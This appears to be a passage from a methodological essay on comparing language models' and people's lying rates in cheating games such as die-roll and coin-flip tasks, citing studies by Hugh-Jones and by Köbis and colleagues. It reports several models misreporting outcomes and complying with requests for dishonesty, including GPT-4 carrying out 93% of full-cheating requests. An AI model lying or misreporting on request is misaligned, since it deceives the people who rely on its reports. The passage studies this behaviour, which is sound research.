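The estimator for human games fails here too. It assumes that half of all honest answers would be even, so *q* is 0.5. In the control condition no answers were even, which gives

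(0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −100%

A negative lying rate has no meaning. If *q* is instead the share of even answers in the control condition, which was zero, the formula gives 0% without a donation and 100% with one. These numbers make more sense, but they measure how much the donation changed the answers and don't show whether the change was a lie. Researchers should use a control condition for people too, because people also tend to think of 7, as Hugh-Jones notes.

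A clearer experiment would have the model write its number in a private note that stays in the conversation. If it wrote 7 and then reported 8, the researcher could see the mismatch. The proper comparison would then be with people whose numbers the experimenter can also see.

### More samples do not add more subjects

Researchers can cheaply draw 1,000 samples from a model. If the model lied in 40% of them, the 95% interval for its lying rate would run from 37% to 43%. If 100 people played once each and 40% lied, the interval would be wider, about 30% to 50%, but it would estimate the lying rate across a population rather than the rate of a single model.

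The interval around the human lying rate shows how much the rate might change if the researcher recruited other people from the same population, while the model's interval covers only further answers from the same model to the same prompt. More samples from the model provide no information about other models or people, and very little about other wordings of the prompt.

In Hugh-Jones's results, for example, GPT-3.5 gave an even number in all 40 runs after the $50 offer. If it had a 7% chance of giving an odd number, 40 even answers in a row would happen only about one time in 18. The runs are therefore fairly strong evidence that odd answers were rare, but only for this model and this message.

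For a claim about language models in general, each model is one subject. Köbis and colleagues tested four, two of them from OpenAI, and all four complied with requests for full cheating in the die-roll task more often than people did. If each model were equally likely to fall above or below the human rate, all four would fall above it one time in 16. Chance is a less convincing explanation because the differences were large, but the researchers chose popular models, so the four are not a random sample of all models.

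A statistical test that treats 1,000 samples from a model and 100 people as two groups of participants can still show that this model's lying rate on this prompt differs from the average in this human population. It would be a mistake to read that result as a difference between machines and people in general.

### Which comparisons are sound

A researcher can reasonably compare a model's lying rate with people's if both receive the same instructions and information and the researcher counts their lies by the same rule. Köbis and colleagues came close to meeting these conditions, though they paid only the human agents. A summary of their result should name the model and the task, as in "GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll game, and people carried out 42%." The claim that GPT-4 is less honest than people goes far beyond this result, and the tax game gives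 a reason to doubt it.

Researchers can also compare the direction of an effect. If a moral reminder reduces lying among both people and models, that similarity is informative even if the models lie more often overall, because researchers compare each group's behaviour with and without the reminder. In Zhang and colleagues' business experiments, effects often had the same direction in models as in people.

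Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings against dishonesty, placing each either in the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions, or at the end of the principal's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped complying with dishonest requests in all six cases. The other three models mostly stopped only when the principal's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. The human agents received no warnings, so we can't tell from these results whether people would respond the same way.

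An experiment can also miss an effect if the lying rate is already near its maximum or minimum. Hugh-Jones's experiment could not have shown that GPT-3.5 lies more for $50 than for $5, because the answers were already all even at $5. These limits also make the size of an effect harder to compare than its direction. A warning could reduce GPT-4's 98% compliance by up to 98 percentage points, but the human agents' 42% by at most 42.

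Claims such as "more honest than 70% of people" are rarely justified. Suppose that 30% of people lie when they play a coin-flip game once, and a model lies in 20% of its samples. If 30% of people always lie and the rest never do, the model lies less often than the group average but is still less honest than 70% of people. If everyone lies 30% of the time, the model is more honest than all of them. We can't tell which is the case from one answer per person.

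To rank a model among people, a researcher would need to collect many answers from each person under the same conditions, then compare the model's lying rate with each person's. The comparison would be fair if the model is one agent with its own probability of lying. If the model's rate instead describes a population, the ranking would make no sense even with these data, because the rate would itself be the share of people who lie.
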